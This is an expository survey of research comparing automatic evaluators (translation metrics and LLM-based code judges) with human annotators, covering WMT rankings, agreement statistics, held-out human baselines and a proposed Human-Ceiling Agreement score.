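With one rating per system, the ceiling √R is 0.12. It rises to 0.77 with 100 ratings and 0.97 with 1,000. Disagreement among the same annotators can therefore greatly limit a judge's score on single translations but barely limit its score on ranking systems.

In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) measured the effect on 1,324 pairs of systems that translated into English at WMT between 2016 and 2019. They resampled the human scores to estimate how often a new evaluation would pick the other system as better. A perfect judge would contradict the human result for about 5% of the pairs, because the human result is sometimes wrong. A second human evaluation of the same size would contradict it for 6.5%. The best of the automatic metrics, BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare a translation with a reference,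 contradicted it for 10.2%, and BLEU for 14.1%.

The 5% doesn't account for half of BERTScore's errors. The metric was also close to chance on most of the pairs people found hard to separate, so mistakes in the human result sometimes counted against it and sometimes in its favour. After correcting for this, Wei and Jia found that BERTScore would still rank the wrong system higher in 8.6% of pairs, even with unlimited text and no human error. These mistakes come from bias in the metric, such as scoring a certain kind of wording too highly, which averaging can't remove. Human disagreement therefore explains much less of a judge's poor performance at ranking systems than at scoring single translations.

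A biased metric can still be more accurate than a small number of human ratings. In Wei and Jia's analysis, human ratings are right on average but vary a lot, while a metric has a slight bias but hardly varies. Across all pairs of systems, BERTScore chose the better one about as often as an evaluation with 600 human judgments per system. Wei and Jia also mention a case from WMT 2020 in which most metrics contradicted the human comparison of two systems, and a second human evaluation agreed with the metrics.

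Even annotators who gave every translation exactly its expected score would need to judge many translations, because systems do better on some sentences than on others. Wei and Jia calculate that detecting a difference of one point out of 100 with about 90% accuracy takes at least 10,000 judgments from such annotators. BERTScore was about as accurate as 300 of these judgments. The five best Chinese-to-English systems of 2019 were within three points of each other. BERTScore showed a statistically significant difference in more than half of the pairs of systems where human ratings showed none, but a biased metric can be consistent and still rank the worse system higher.

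All of these figures depend on WMT's annotators, a mix of crowd workers and researchers, being right on average. Wei and Jia acknowledge that professionals can rank systems differently. If professional judgment is the standard, a crowd's preference for literal translations is a bias that more crowd ratings will not remove.

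## Translation metrics ranked alongside human annotators

WMT ranks translation metrics every year by how well they agree with human annotators, but it has rarely included people in the rankings, so they don't show whether the best metric is as good as a human annotator. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) compares the two on seven test sets from 2020 to 2024. For each test set, one set of MQM annotations was used as the reference, and other people's annotations of the same translations were ranked alongside the metrics. Metrics often ranked level with the human annotators or above them.

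### Keeping the annotators apart

WMT divides each test set among several annotators, so a complete set of scores usually comes from several people. In Freitag and colleagues' 2020 data for English to German, six translators shared the work, and each translation was annotated three times. The simplest way to get three complete sets would be to put every translation's first annotation in one set, its second in another and its third in the last.

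The same translator could then contribute to more than one set. Suppose a translator who likes literal translations scores half of the documents for the reference set and the other half for a set that competes with the metrics. Both sets will favour systems that translate literally, so they will agree partly because the same person worked on both, and the human baseline will look stronger than it is.

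Proietti and colleagues therefore divided the six translators into three separate groups. One group supplied the reference and the other two entered the ranking. The translators had not all worked on the same texts, so no division covered every segment. The researchers used an optimisation program to find the division that kept the most segments, which was 681 of the 1,418 English segments. The loss was worst for English to German in 2023, where seven sets of annotations had only 145 segments in common.

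Some of the human entries used methods other than MQM, including ESA, plain ratings from 0 to 6 by professionals, and Direct Assessment on a scale with seven labelled points.

### The two scores

The researchers used soft pairwise accuracy, WMT's official measure in 2024, to assess how well each evaluator (a metric or a group of people) ranked systems. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) recounts that researchers had earlier used Pearson's r, which a single very bad system can distort. Suppose people give five systems average scores of 80, 81, 82, 83 and 20, and a metric gives them 83, 82, 81, 80 and 20. Pearson's r is 0.997, although the metric reverses the order of the four good systems. Plain pairwise accuracy is only 0.40, because the metric orders just four of the ten pairs correctly. Soft pairwise accuracy also uses p-values to compare the statistical confidence of the evaluator's and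 the reference's rankings of each pair.

For single segments, the researchers compared translations of the same source text using tie-calibrated pairwise accuracy:

accuracy = (C + T₂) / (C + D + T₁ + T₂)

C is the number of pairs that the evaluator and the reference put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. T₂ is the number of pairs tied in both sets of scores, and T₁ is the number tied in only one. If 45 pairs out of 100 are in the same order, 10 are in opposite orders, 15 are tied in both sets, and 30 are tied in only one, the accuracy is 60%.

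Most metrics would almost never give two translations the same score, because their scores have many decimal places. The measure therefore counts two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold, which is set for each evaluator at the value that gives the best result. This creates a minimum score, because a high enough threshold ties every pair, and the evaluator then scores the share of ties in the reference. For English to Spanish in 2024, the minimum was 61.0%. Two dummy metrics scored exactly this by giving all translations of a text the same value.

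### Results from 2020 to 2024

The table compares the best human group with the best metric on each test set, in percent. The best human group used MQM on every test set except English to Spanish, where the only human group used ESA.

| Test set | Shared segments | Systems, best human group | Systems, best metric | Segments, best human group | Segments, best metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, English to German | 681 | 96.5 | 86.8 | 58.9 | 51.7 |
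| 2020, Chinese to English | 895 | 92.1 | 72.6 | 55.7 | 50.7 |
| 2022, English to German | 583 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 61.1 | 59.3 |
| 2022, English to Chinese | 1,065 | 87.2 | 87.7 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| 2023, English to German | 145 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 58.4 | 62.5 |
| 2023, Chinese to English | 687 | 95.5 | 93.2 | 52.9 | 54.6 |
| 2024, English to Spanish | 449 | 80.1 | 86.1 | 63.8 | 69.2 |

People led on both measures only in 2020, and that year's rankings contain only metrics from around that time, with none of the strong metrics from 2022 onwards. The researchers added newer metrics to older test sets only if the developers hadn't trained them on those sets. The human lead in 2020 is therefore not evidence that people would beat later metrics on the same translations.

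At the system level, many of the differences between evaluators are too small to be reliable. The researchers sorted the evaluators into clusters, starting a new one at the first evaluator that differed significantly from any already in the current cluster. For English to German in 2022, MetricX-23-QE-XXL, a metric that works without a reference translation, shared the top cluster with both MQM groups. Evaluators in the same cluster aren't necessarily equally good. For Chinese to English in 2020, the top cluster included human groups scoring from 79.2 to 92.1.

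Annotators following the same instructions could also get very different results. On the 2022 English-to-German segments, one MQM group came first with 61.1, while the other scored 55.6 and ranked behind several metrics. The best metric scored 59.3. Whether metrics had reached human level on this test set therefore depends on which group of professionals is the standard.

The table slightly favours the metrics, because it shows the best of several dozen metrics but the best of at most six human groups. The more entries there are, the more likely it is that one of them does well by luck.

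### Whether the metrics have reached human level

Proietti and colleagues consider it too early to say so. They suspect that part of the metrics' lead on segments comes from the measure used, tie-calibrated accuracy. Perrella and colleagues had earlier found that it favours evaluators with continuous scores, whereas people give scores in steps. For example, the reference might have ties on 50% of pairs, while an MQM annotator's scores are equal on 30% and within one point of each other on 70%, with no differences between zero and one point. No threshold for counting close scores as ties would give this annotator ties on 50% of pairs, but one can do so for a metric with continuous scores.

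Another ranking in Proietti and colleagues' paper shows how misleading the measure can be. For English to German in 2023, they replaced the MQM reference with Direct Assessment scores from 0 to 100, which probably contain fewer ties. The three MQM groups then scored 42.2, 47.0 and 48.9 on segments, about the same as a baseline that assigns random scores (47.9), but between 91.4 and 94.2 on systems. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a language model to list errors in the MQM style, ranked near the top on systems but scored only 43.1 on segments, well below chrF's 54.7. Against an MQM reference, GEMBA-MQM had scored 59.2 and chrF 49.4. The segment score thus depends largely on whether an evaluator's scores have the same form as the reference.

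This bias can't explain all of the results, because MQM annotators came first on segments in three of the seven test sets. It also doesn't affect soft pairwise accuracy, on which metrics and people often tied.

Poor annotation may have made human annotators look worse than they are. In 2023, four of the six human groups for English to German were in the second cluster at the system level, together with BLEU. One of these, the MQM group from the ESA study, had marked about a seventh as many errors as WMT's own annotators. The test set's 145 segments were also too few for dependable scores. When the researchers left out the three groups that had annotated the fewest segments, they could use 376 segments. The best MQM group and GEMBA-MQM then tied for first place at 97.1, and BLEU fell to the fifth cluster. At the segment level, the best metric still scored higher than the best MQM group, 62.2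 to 60.0.

The translations may also have been too easy to evaluate. The 2024 ranking includes a metric called sentinel-cand-mqm that receives only the translation, without the source text or a reference, so it can assess whether the Spanish reads well but not whether it means the same as the English. At the system level it scored 78.5, in the same cluster as the ESA annotators (80.1), and at the segment level it scored higher than they did (66.4 to 63.8). Proietti and colleagues infer that the translations may have differed only in minor points of fluency. A test on such translations can't show whether a metric would detect a serious mistranslation as reliably as a person would. The researchers also cite other studies in which metrics did worse on unfamiliar subjects and missed errors such as a wrong number, gender or word sense.

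A metric might also agree with the reference because it has learned the habits of the people who wrote it. A metric that outranks ESA annotators may simply produce scores distributed more like MQM scores, and one that outranks other MQM annotators may have learned how particular raters mark errors. According to Proietti and colleagues, Finkelstein and colleagues (2024) deliberately optimised a metric to match the raters and reached exceptionally high agreement with the reference. Like a judge that knows how severe each annotator is, such a metric can exceed the correlation ceiling without getting any better at recognising good translations.

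The additional rankings partly test whether the metrics had merely learned one group's habits. For English to German in 2023, each of three separate MQM groups served as the reference in turn. The leading metric for systems changed from GEMBA-MQM to BLEURT-20 when the second group was the reference, so the choice of raters affects which metric looks best. But on segments, the best metric beat the best remaining MQM group by about two to five points whichever group was the reference. A metric that had learned only one group's habits would have lost that lead when another group was the reference. The metrics could still have learned habits common to all three groups, for example from MQM annotations of earlier test sets.

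Another, less suspicious explanation is that a metric's scores may be less noisy than those of one group of annotators. Outranking that group therefore shows only that the metric is a competitive substitute for those annotators on that test.

To make further progress measurable, Proietti and colleagues propose harder test sets, including texts chosen to mislead metrics or texts on subjects absent from the metrics' training data. They also suggest better annotation and methods that increase agreement between annotators. With a larger budget, organisers could collect several annotations per translation and look for a consensus, or include more segments.

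### Harder test sets in 2025

WMT adopted some of these ideas in 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". The organisers used a program to select source texts that were likely to be hard to translate, made the segments longer and added languages. But the second set of human scores arrived late, so they could not include human annotators in the main score comparison.

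Lavie and colleagues report that on the harder test, sentinel-cand, a metric from the same family that receives only the translation, scored 0.572 for systems, far behind GPT-4.1's 0.849. On single translations, however, it scored 0.494, still marginally ahead of GPT-4.1 at 0.489. Even with harder texts, a metric could therefore match GPT-4.1 on single translations without using the source.

The second set of annotations did arrive in time for two other comparisons. In one, judges marked the location and severity of each error, and the organisers computed F1 over the marked characters, with half credit for the wrong severity. The second annotator beat every automatic judge in all 14 language pairs with two sets of annotations. The annotators' F1 scores for the individual pairs average 40.0, although the paper prints an average of 47.5. The best automatic judge, GemSpanEval, a language model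 trained on past MQM annotations, averaged 13.0 on the same pairs.

The size of this lead depends on how people mark very bad translations. For English to Maasai, annotators often marked the whole segment as an error. These long marks weigh heavily because the measure counts characters, and the second annotator scored 93.4 against 35.4 for the best judge. For English to Japanese, the annotator scored only slightly higher, with 12.0 against 10.1. When the organisers instead calculated F1 for each translation and averaged the results, the lead for Japanese was much clearer, at 64.3 to 44.8. People were thus still better at locating errors in 2025, even though two people often disagreed about the exact words.

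The other comparison tested how well each judge identified catastrophic translations, those that the first annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. Lavie and colleagues gave each judge the cut-off that best separated these from the rest and measured F1. The table's last column shows results for the dummy judge, which never receives the translation.

| English to | Second annotator | Best automatic judge | Dummy judge |
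|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% | 76% |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% | 8% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 67% | 18% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% | 26% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% | 14% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% | 13% |

Human annotators were clearly ahead of the judges in Egyptian Arabic, Serbian and Bhojpuri, where systems often used the wrong language, dialect or script. An annotator who speaks the language notices this at once, while many judges gave such output acceptable scores. In Icelandic, the best judge was ahead of the annotator. The Russian figures can't show whether people or judges did better, because the second annotator identified the translations that the first had rated catastrophic no better than the dummy did.

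Some metrics also did worse on systems whose developers might have used a metric in training. When Lavie and colleagues removed these systems and kept mainly general language models and public translation services, COMET-22's score for ranking systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's barely changed. A developer who optimises a system for COMET can raise its COMET score without making its translations better for readers. A metric that agrees with human judgements on one year's systems may therefore do worse once developers start to optimise for it.

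Other researchers contributed texts designed to mislead judges, as Proietti and colleagues had suggested. One collection contains translations that start correctly and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. Popular metrics such as CometKiwi often gave these translations high scores. Another collection contains pairs of translations that differ only in the gender of a worker, which the source doesn't specify. Every judge in the analysis scored the masculine and feminine versions significantly differently, with average gaps ranging from under 4% to over 100%. Neither collection includes a human baseline, but an attentive reader is unlikely to miss a change of subject in a translation.

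### Longer texts

People should have an advantage over metrics on longer texts, because they can notice when a name, tone or form of address changes between paragraphs. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether human scores reflect this. Ten professional translators used ESA to annotate English-to-Korean translations from WMT 2025. Some documents came from a single system, while others combined segments from several, so wording and style could change from one segment to the next.

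Human ESA scores for individual segments averaged 86.1 for the coherent documents and 86.9 for the mixed ones, well within the researchers' three-point limit for equivalence. None of the 14 metrics they tested penalised the mixed documents either, including those designed for whole documents. But when three people compared 102 pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that read like the work of a single translator, they picked the coherent passage 87.3% of the time.

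ESA annotators' scores don't measure coherence, so a metric can match them on long texts without being able to judge it. Longer segments alone don't restore the human lead over metrics that Proietti and colleagues were looking for. A test of coherence would need to have people rate consistency directly and evaluate the metrics on the same task.

For 2026, WMT changed how it scores the location of errors. The new measure pairs each error that a judge marks with at most one error marked by a human annotator, and minor errors count a quarter as much as major ones. A marked paragraph now counts as one error instead of hundreds of characters, which should reduce the influence of entirely wrong translations. WMT's five planned baselines for this task are all programs, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. Determining whether Gemini 3.6 Flash's 2026 score of 0.736 on single translations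 is better than a person's would require a second group of annotators, scored on the same translations against the same reference.

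## Code judges compared with a held-out human

Several papers conclude that an automatic judge assesses code about as well as a programmer does. Whether that conclusion holds often depends on which human score the researchers compare with the judge's.

### Judges that appear to match programmers

Zhou and colleagues built SWE-Judge from several prompts to one small language model, GPT-4o mini. Different prompts have the model grade the code, reconsider that grade, compare the code with a reference solution, or write tests and decide whether the code would pass them. SWE-Judge tries combinations of these prompts on ten outputs that people have already graded. It keeps the combination that correlates best with their grades and averages the scores from those prompts.

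The researchers computed Cohen's kappa between SWE-Judge and each annotator, and between each pair of annotators. This comparison is fair in one respect, because both sets of kappas use individual annotators' grades rather than a pooled label. They later revised the work and published it as *SE-Jury* (2025).

| Average kappa | Two annotators | Annotator and judge, first version | Annotator and judge, final version |
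|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python snippets (CoNaLa) | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Hearthstone cards | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Patches | 0.60 | 0.67 | similar to two annotators |
| Summaries of code | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The first version described the judge's agreement with annotators on code and patches as "comparable" to the annotators' agreement with one another, which the final version changed to "close to". Even "close to" overstates the agreement on CoNaLa, where the judge's kappa is about two thirds of the annotators'. For summaries, both versions reported that the judge agreed with annotators far less than they agreed with one another.

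The judge's kappa on CoNaLa fell, but it ordered the snippets equally well in both versions, with a Kendall's tau of 0.60 against the pooled grades. Kappa counts only exact matches. The judge scores code from 0 to 100 and converts the result to the annotators' scale, so a small shift in its scores can change many grades without changing their order. The researchers also changed the trial, using 20 graded outputs instead of ten and leaving them out of the final test.

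A kappa of 0.26 is a low standard to match. If all five grades were equally common, a judge with this kappa would agree with an annotator on only about 41 snippets in 100, compared with 20 by chance. SWE-Judge's fairly high correlation with the pooled grades suggests that most of its errors are small, but the kappa alone doesn't show this.

A perfect judge would score much higher than 0.26. When annotators accept about half of the items, kappa for yes-or-no verdicts behaves like a correlation, so a perfect judge can reach roughly the square root of the kappa between two annotators. This limit is 0.51 for a kappa of 0.26, and 0.77 for patches, which annotators rated 0 or 1. SWE-Judge's 0.67 on patches is better than a typical annotator's 0.60 but below the limit. On CoNaLa, a judge "comparable to humans" would be about as unreliable as a single programmer.

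*Trace2Eval* (2026), a benchmark of 129 tasks based on real use of coding agents, reports a more recent favourable result. It compared judge agents and people with a set of human grades in which any disagreements had been resolved. The judge agreed with these grades on whether software was usable at all 93.0% of the time, and people did so 92.9% of the time. This measure only separates a grade of zero from all higher grades, so a judge that never gave a zero would also score well if nearly all the software was usable. On the full range of grades, the judge matched or beat people on some aspects of quality, such as architecture.

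### A comparison with two evaluators

Wang and colleagues reported how well each judge's scores correlated with the mean of the study's two evaluators' scores. The evaluators' correlation with each other is too low a baseline for comparison, so the second row of the table uses the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate how well a third, similar evaluator would correlate with that mean.

| Pearson correlation | Code translation | Code generation | Code summarisation |
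|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator with the other | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| A third evaluator with the mean (estimate) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Best language-model judge with the mean | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Best text-similarity metric with the mean | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Wang and colleagues describe the best judge of code translation, BatchEval, as near-human. It has the language model GPT-4o score ten answers at a time and repeats this five times with different groupings. Its gap to a person is 0.05 by the first row and 0.08 by the second, so the description is still reasonable. In code generation, the gap grows from 0.11 to 0.15. The best language model there, DeepSeek-V2.5, was barely ahead of METEOR, a metric that matches words with a reference answer, and was slightly behind it by Spearman's coefficient.

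The language models were at a disadvantage because, unlike the human evaluators, they could not see a reference answer. This may help explain their poor results on summaries, where every model did worse than ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with the reference. The evaluators may have preferred summaries that resembled the reference. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what later models can do.

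### Judges look best where people disagree

A single score for a whole dataset combines items that everyone rates alike with items that divide the annotators. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sorted items by how many annotators chose the most common label. In one of its datasets, MNLI, five people labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, labelled each item 20 times so that its most common answer could be used.

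| Annotators who chose the majority label | Share of items | Alpha among annotators | Alpha between judge and majority | Annotators matching the majority | Judge matching the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 100% | 89% |
| Four | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 80% | 78% |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 60% | 61% |
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 88% | 82% |

Measured by alpha, the judge did slightly better than people overall and far better on the items that divided them. Elangovan and colleagues call this an illusion, because the judge did worse than people on the items with a clear answer. The last two columns show that most of the apparent lead came from comparing the judge and the annotators with different things. Alpha among annotators compares individuals with one another, while the judge's alpha compares the judge with the majority. When both are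 compared with the majority, the judge's large lead on divisive items shrinks to one percentage point.

The researchers also showed that a program choosing labels at random can seem better than people. If two annotators give opposite yes-or-no answers to every item, they agree 0% of the time. A random answer always matches one of them, so it agrees with each annotator about half the time. The random program's weakness becomes obvious only when the dataset includes enough items on which the two annotators agree.

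Another problem is that people and language models make different kinds of errors. Agreement coefficients correct for random errors, which differ from one annotator to the next, but a language model tends to repeat its errors. When the model Mistral Large rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it never gave a 1 and almost never gave a 5, although the annotators' median rating was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. This difference isn't visible in Mistral's alpha of 0.49 with the median, which is close to the 0.55 among annotators.

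For questions of taste, Elangovan and colleagues also suggest comparing the spread of ratings. They group items by their median human rating and use Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much the judge's ratings in each group differ from the full set of human ratings. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. This method doesn't require a single correct rating, but grouping can hide errors on individual items, so they recommend using it with the results for each level of agreement.

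The five annotators have an alpha of 1.00 on unanimous items only because the researchers selected those items for unanimity. A sixth annotator would probably disagree with them sometimes, and might score close to the judge's 0.83.

### Three ways to measure the gap

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* applies this kind of sorting to software and adds a held-out human. It reuses ratings from three earlier studies, together with the judge that did best in each:

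- **Code summaries.** Three people rated each of 1,163 summaries of Java or Python code for content adequacy (whether the summary covers what the code does), conciseness and fluency. The judge was GPT-4-turbo.
- **Commit messages.** Six people rated 400 notes in which developers had described a change to their code. One rating was for how well the note explained what had changed, and the other for how well it explained why. The judge was GPT-4.
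- **Readability.** Nine computer science students rated 124 short pieces of Java code. The judge was Mistral Large.

The researchers used the median rating as the pooled label and ordinal alpha, which treats near misses as smaller disagreements. They calculated three gaps, each of which is positive when people are ahead:

raw gap = α(annotators with one another) − α(judge with the pooled label)

matched gap = α(held-out annotator with the median of the others) − α(judge with the pooled label)

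pairwise gap = average α(two annotators) − average α(judge and one annotator)

The raw gap, the usual comparison, favours the judge because only the judge is compared with a pooled label. For the matched gap, the researchers hold out each annotator in turn and compute one alpha from all the resulting pairs of ratings. The pairwise gap avoids pooling, as Zhou and colleagues did.

| Ratings | Judge with pooled label | Annotators with one another | Held-out annotator with the others | Pairwise gap |
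|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, content adequacy | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Java summaries, conciseness | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Java summaries, fluency | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Python summaries, content adequacy | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Python summaries, conciseness | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Python summaries, fluency | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
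| Commit messages, why it changed | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| Readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

The held-out annotator was ahead of the judge in all nine rows, although the raw gap would have put the judge ahead in the last two. For readability, the raw gap is 0.23 − 0.28 = −0.05, and the matched gap is 0.40 − 0.28 = 0.12. The 0.17 difference comes entirely from pooling the other annotators' ratings. With only 124 pieces of code, neither the matched gap nor the pairwise gap for readability is statistically significant.

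Pooling matters less for the summaries because there are only two other annotators. The researchers think the matched comparison needs at least four annotators to remove much noise. The large gaps on summaries don't depend on pooling, since GPT-4-turbo was also clearly behind in the pairwise comparison.

GPT-4 came closest to people when rating commit messages on why a change was made. The matched gap of 0.03 was not statistically significant, although the pairwise gap of 0.04 was. The study that collected the ratings concluded that GPT-4 was comparable to people, because its correlation with the average of six people's ratings was close to the correlations between pairs of people. That conclusion was nearly right for why a change was made but wrong for what had changed, where the matched gap was 0.24.

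### Putting a human in the judge's place

The researchers then grouped the items by how much the annotators agreed. They divided summaries by whether all three annotators gave the same rating, only two did, or all three differed. They called a commit message contested if the highest and lowest of its six ratings were at least two points apart. By this measure, 45% of messages were contested on what had changed and 50% on why.

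On contested summaries, GPT-4-turbo appeared to do much better than a held-out human annotator. For content adequacy, its alpha with the pooled label was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the held-out annotator's was close to zero. The matched gap was −0.43 in both languages and statistically significant in each.

The way the researchers selected these items could explain the lead. If two annotators give a summary a 2 and a 4, it counts as contested because they disagree. An independent third person might well give it a 3, the median of those two ratings. That person then seems a better judge than either annotator, even if all three are equally good. GPT-4-turbo has the same advantage, because its scores played no part in choosing the items.

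To measure this effect, the researchers held out one annotator, used the other two to decide which summaries were contested, and calculated the held-out annotator's lead as if that person were the judge. They repeated this for each of the three ratings and averaged the results. They then scored GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries against the same two annotators.

| Matched gap on contested summaries, content adequacy | Java | Python |
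|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, original comparison | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Human in the judge's place | −0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo, under the same conditions as the human | −0.26 | −0.30 |

When a held-out human took the judge's place, their lead was about as large as GPT-4-turbo's in the original comparison, and larger than GPT-4-turbo's under the same conditions. The original result therefore isn't evidence that the model judges difficult summaries better than people do. The original comparison also included only 23 contested Java summaries and 68 contested Python summaries.

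Each commit message had six ratings, which allowed another check. The researchers used three annotators' ratings to identify contested messages, and the other three annotators' ratings for the human baseline and the pooled label for the judge. They averaged the results over all 20 ways to choose the first three annotators. Because the baseline came from different people, chance disagreement among the annotators who sorted the messages no longer lowered it.

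For the reasons behind a change, GPT-4's lead on contested messages shrank from 0.24 in the raw comparison to 0.06 with a held-out human and 0.03 with separate groups. It still had a small but statistically significant lead of 0.07 in the pairwise comparison. GPT-4 was therefore roughly as good as one annotator at this task.

Selecting items by agreement can also make people look too good, because when all six annotators agree, each one matches the others by definition. The researchers therefore used five annotators to identify the unanimous messages and compared the sixth with them. The sixth annotator's alpha was 0.93 for what had changed and 0.76 for why, instead of 1.00. GPT-4 was still significantly worse. In a similar check on readability, Mistral Large's shortfall on the items with the most agreement fell from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant.

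### Newer models on the same ratings

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* also tests Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, as well as SE-Jury and CodeVisionary, two methods that combine several assessments from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. In CodeVisionary, several agents score the code separately and then negotiate a joint score. None of the five was consistently better than the older judges. Each had a higher alpha with the pooled label than the original judge in at most four of the nine comparisons.

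On summaries that all three annotators rated alike, the five judges' alphas were between 0.52 and 0.68 for content adequacy, between 0.20 and 0.40 for fluency, and between −0.28 and 0.55 for conciseness. GPT-4-turbo had reached 0.63 for content adequacy in Java and 0.68 in Python. On unanimous commit messages, the judges' alphas were between 0.69 and 0.81 for describing what had changed. They were between −0.33 and 0.30 for explaining why, but most of these messages had similar ratings, which lowers alpha even when a judge makes few errors.

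The researchers reused the older studies' prompts without adapting them to the new models. Some of the newer models' poor results, especially on conciseness, could also come from rating consistently more strictly or more leniently than the humans, since a constant difference in severity lowers alpha. A developer could correct that difference with a few human ratings, but not a wrong ranking.

Readability was the main exception. CodeVisionary had an alpha of 0.52 with the pooled label and SE-Jury 0.46, against 0.40 for a held-out student. Neither lead was statistically significant in the main comparison, but CodeVisionary's was when the researchers compared it and the held-out student with the same eight people. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 reached only 0.17 to 0.19. Students agreed so little about readability that the median of eight ratings was much easier to predict than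 any one student's rating. Combining several assessments may have helped CodeVisionary and SE-Jury in the same way.

### Human-Ceiling Agreement

It is hard to rank judges using separate results for each stratum, so the researchers propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), a single score that gives more weight to items on which people agree. A score of 0 means the judge is no closer to the annotators than random ratings are, and a score of 1 means it is as close to them as they are to one another.

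For each item, C is the average distance between two annotators' ratings, D is the average distance between the judge's rating and the annotators', and R is the average distance between a random rating and the annotators'. The random ratings have the same frequencies as the human ratings in the whole dataset. The item's weight, w, is R − C, or zero if R − C is negative. The score is

HCA = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C)

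The table includes two items from the researchers' example and adds the averaging function, which three reviewers rated 5, 4 and 2. It treats all ratings from 1 to 5 as equally common.

| Annotators' ratings | Judge's rating | R | C | D | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 5, 4, 2 (averaging function) | 4 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

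The judge's HCA is (2.00 × 1.00 + 0.67 × 1.00) / (2.00 × 2.00 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60. The averaging function doesn't affect the result because its reviewers disagreed more than random ratings would have, which gives it a weight of zero. In the real data, between 4% and 34% of items had a weight of zero. Contested messages made up half of the ratings for why a change was made but received only 17% of the weight.

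Despite its name, HCA can exceed 1, because a score of 1 marks the level of a typical annotator. On the item rated 4, 4 and 3, the judge is closer to the annotators than they are to one another. If it had also given the first item a 5, its HCA would have been 1.05.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.59 on rating the content adequacy of Java summaries and 0.79 on rating how well commit messages described what had changed, the highest of any judge on both. The original judges scored nearly as high, with 0.57 for GPT-4-turbo on the summaries and 0.75 for GPT-4 on the commit messages, and the differences are too small to show which judge is better. QwQ-32B, an older open-weight model, scored highest on rating how well commit messages explained why a change was made, with 0.91. All three newer general models scored between −0.42 and −0.32 on the conciseness of Java summaries, so their ratings were further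 from the annotators' than random ratings were. This can happen when annotators give most summaries the same rating and a judge usually gives a different one.

For readability, most judges scored between 0.6 and 1.1, with wide confidence intervals. People agreed with each other only slightly more than random ratings would have, so even a small improvement on chance covers much of the gap between chance and human agreement. The researchers recommend publishing the size of that gap next to the HCA. A team that read only the scores could conclude that judges were better at readability than at content adequacy, although the readability ratings contain much less information.

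### Developers choosing between two pieces of code

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on deciding which piece of generated code a developer would rather use. It used choices that developers had made between two models' answers while working with language models, with at least 500 choices from each of three settings. In completion, a model suggests code at the cursor. In editing, a developer selects code and describes a change. In chat, the developer asks for help in a conversation.

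The judges saw each pair of answers twice, in reverse order the second time, and many changed their choice. The researchers report accuracy over all pairs, which appears to count these changes as errors, and accuracy over only the pairs on which a judge was consistent. For a human comparison, several annotators judged 30 of the examples in each setting, and the researchers checked how often the majority picked the same answer as the original developer.

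| Agreement with the developer's choice | Annotators' majority | Best judge, all pairs | Best judge, consistent pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 83.3% | 60.8% | 68.1% |
| Editing | 66.7% | 47.0% | 56.1% |
| Chat | 70.0% | 57.6% | 67.4% |

Mittal and colleagues conclude that the best judges are only 6 to 18 percentage points better than chance on the consistent pairs. On all pairs, they report that the human beats the best judge by 22.5 points for completion, 15.9 for editing and 12.4 for chat, but the figures for editing give a lead of 19.7 points.

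This lead probably overstates the difference between a judge and one programmer. A majority of several people is usually better than one person at predicting someone else's choice, and the annotators didn't have to give the same answer twice. The figures for consistent pairs probably understate the difference, because they can exclude pairs that are hard for the judge. In chat, the judge with 67.4% was consistent on only about 36% of pairs. The human figures are also imprecise, because there are only 30 examples per setting. The 95% confidence interval for editing runs from about 49% to 81%, which includes the best judge's result on consistent pairs.

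The annotators' majority vote disagreed with the developer on a third of the edits. Developers know things about their project and their intentions that annotators and judges can't learn from the code. This limits any judge's score and may explain why both people and judges did worst on editing. For completion, the human lead is probably too large for the small sample to explain all of it.

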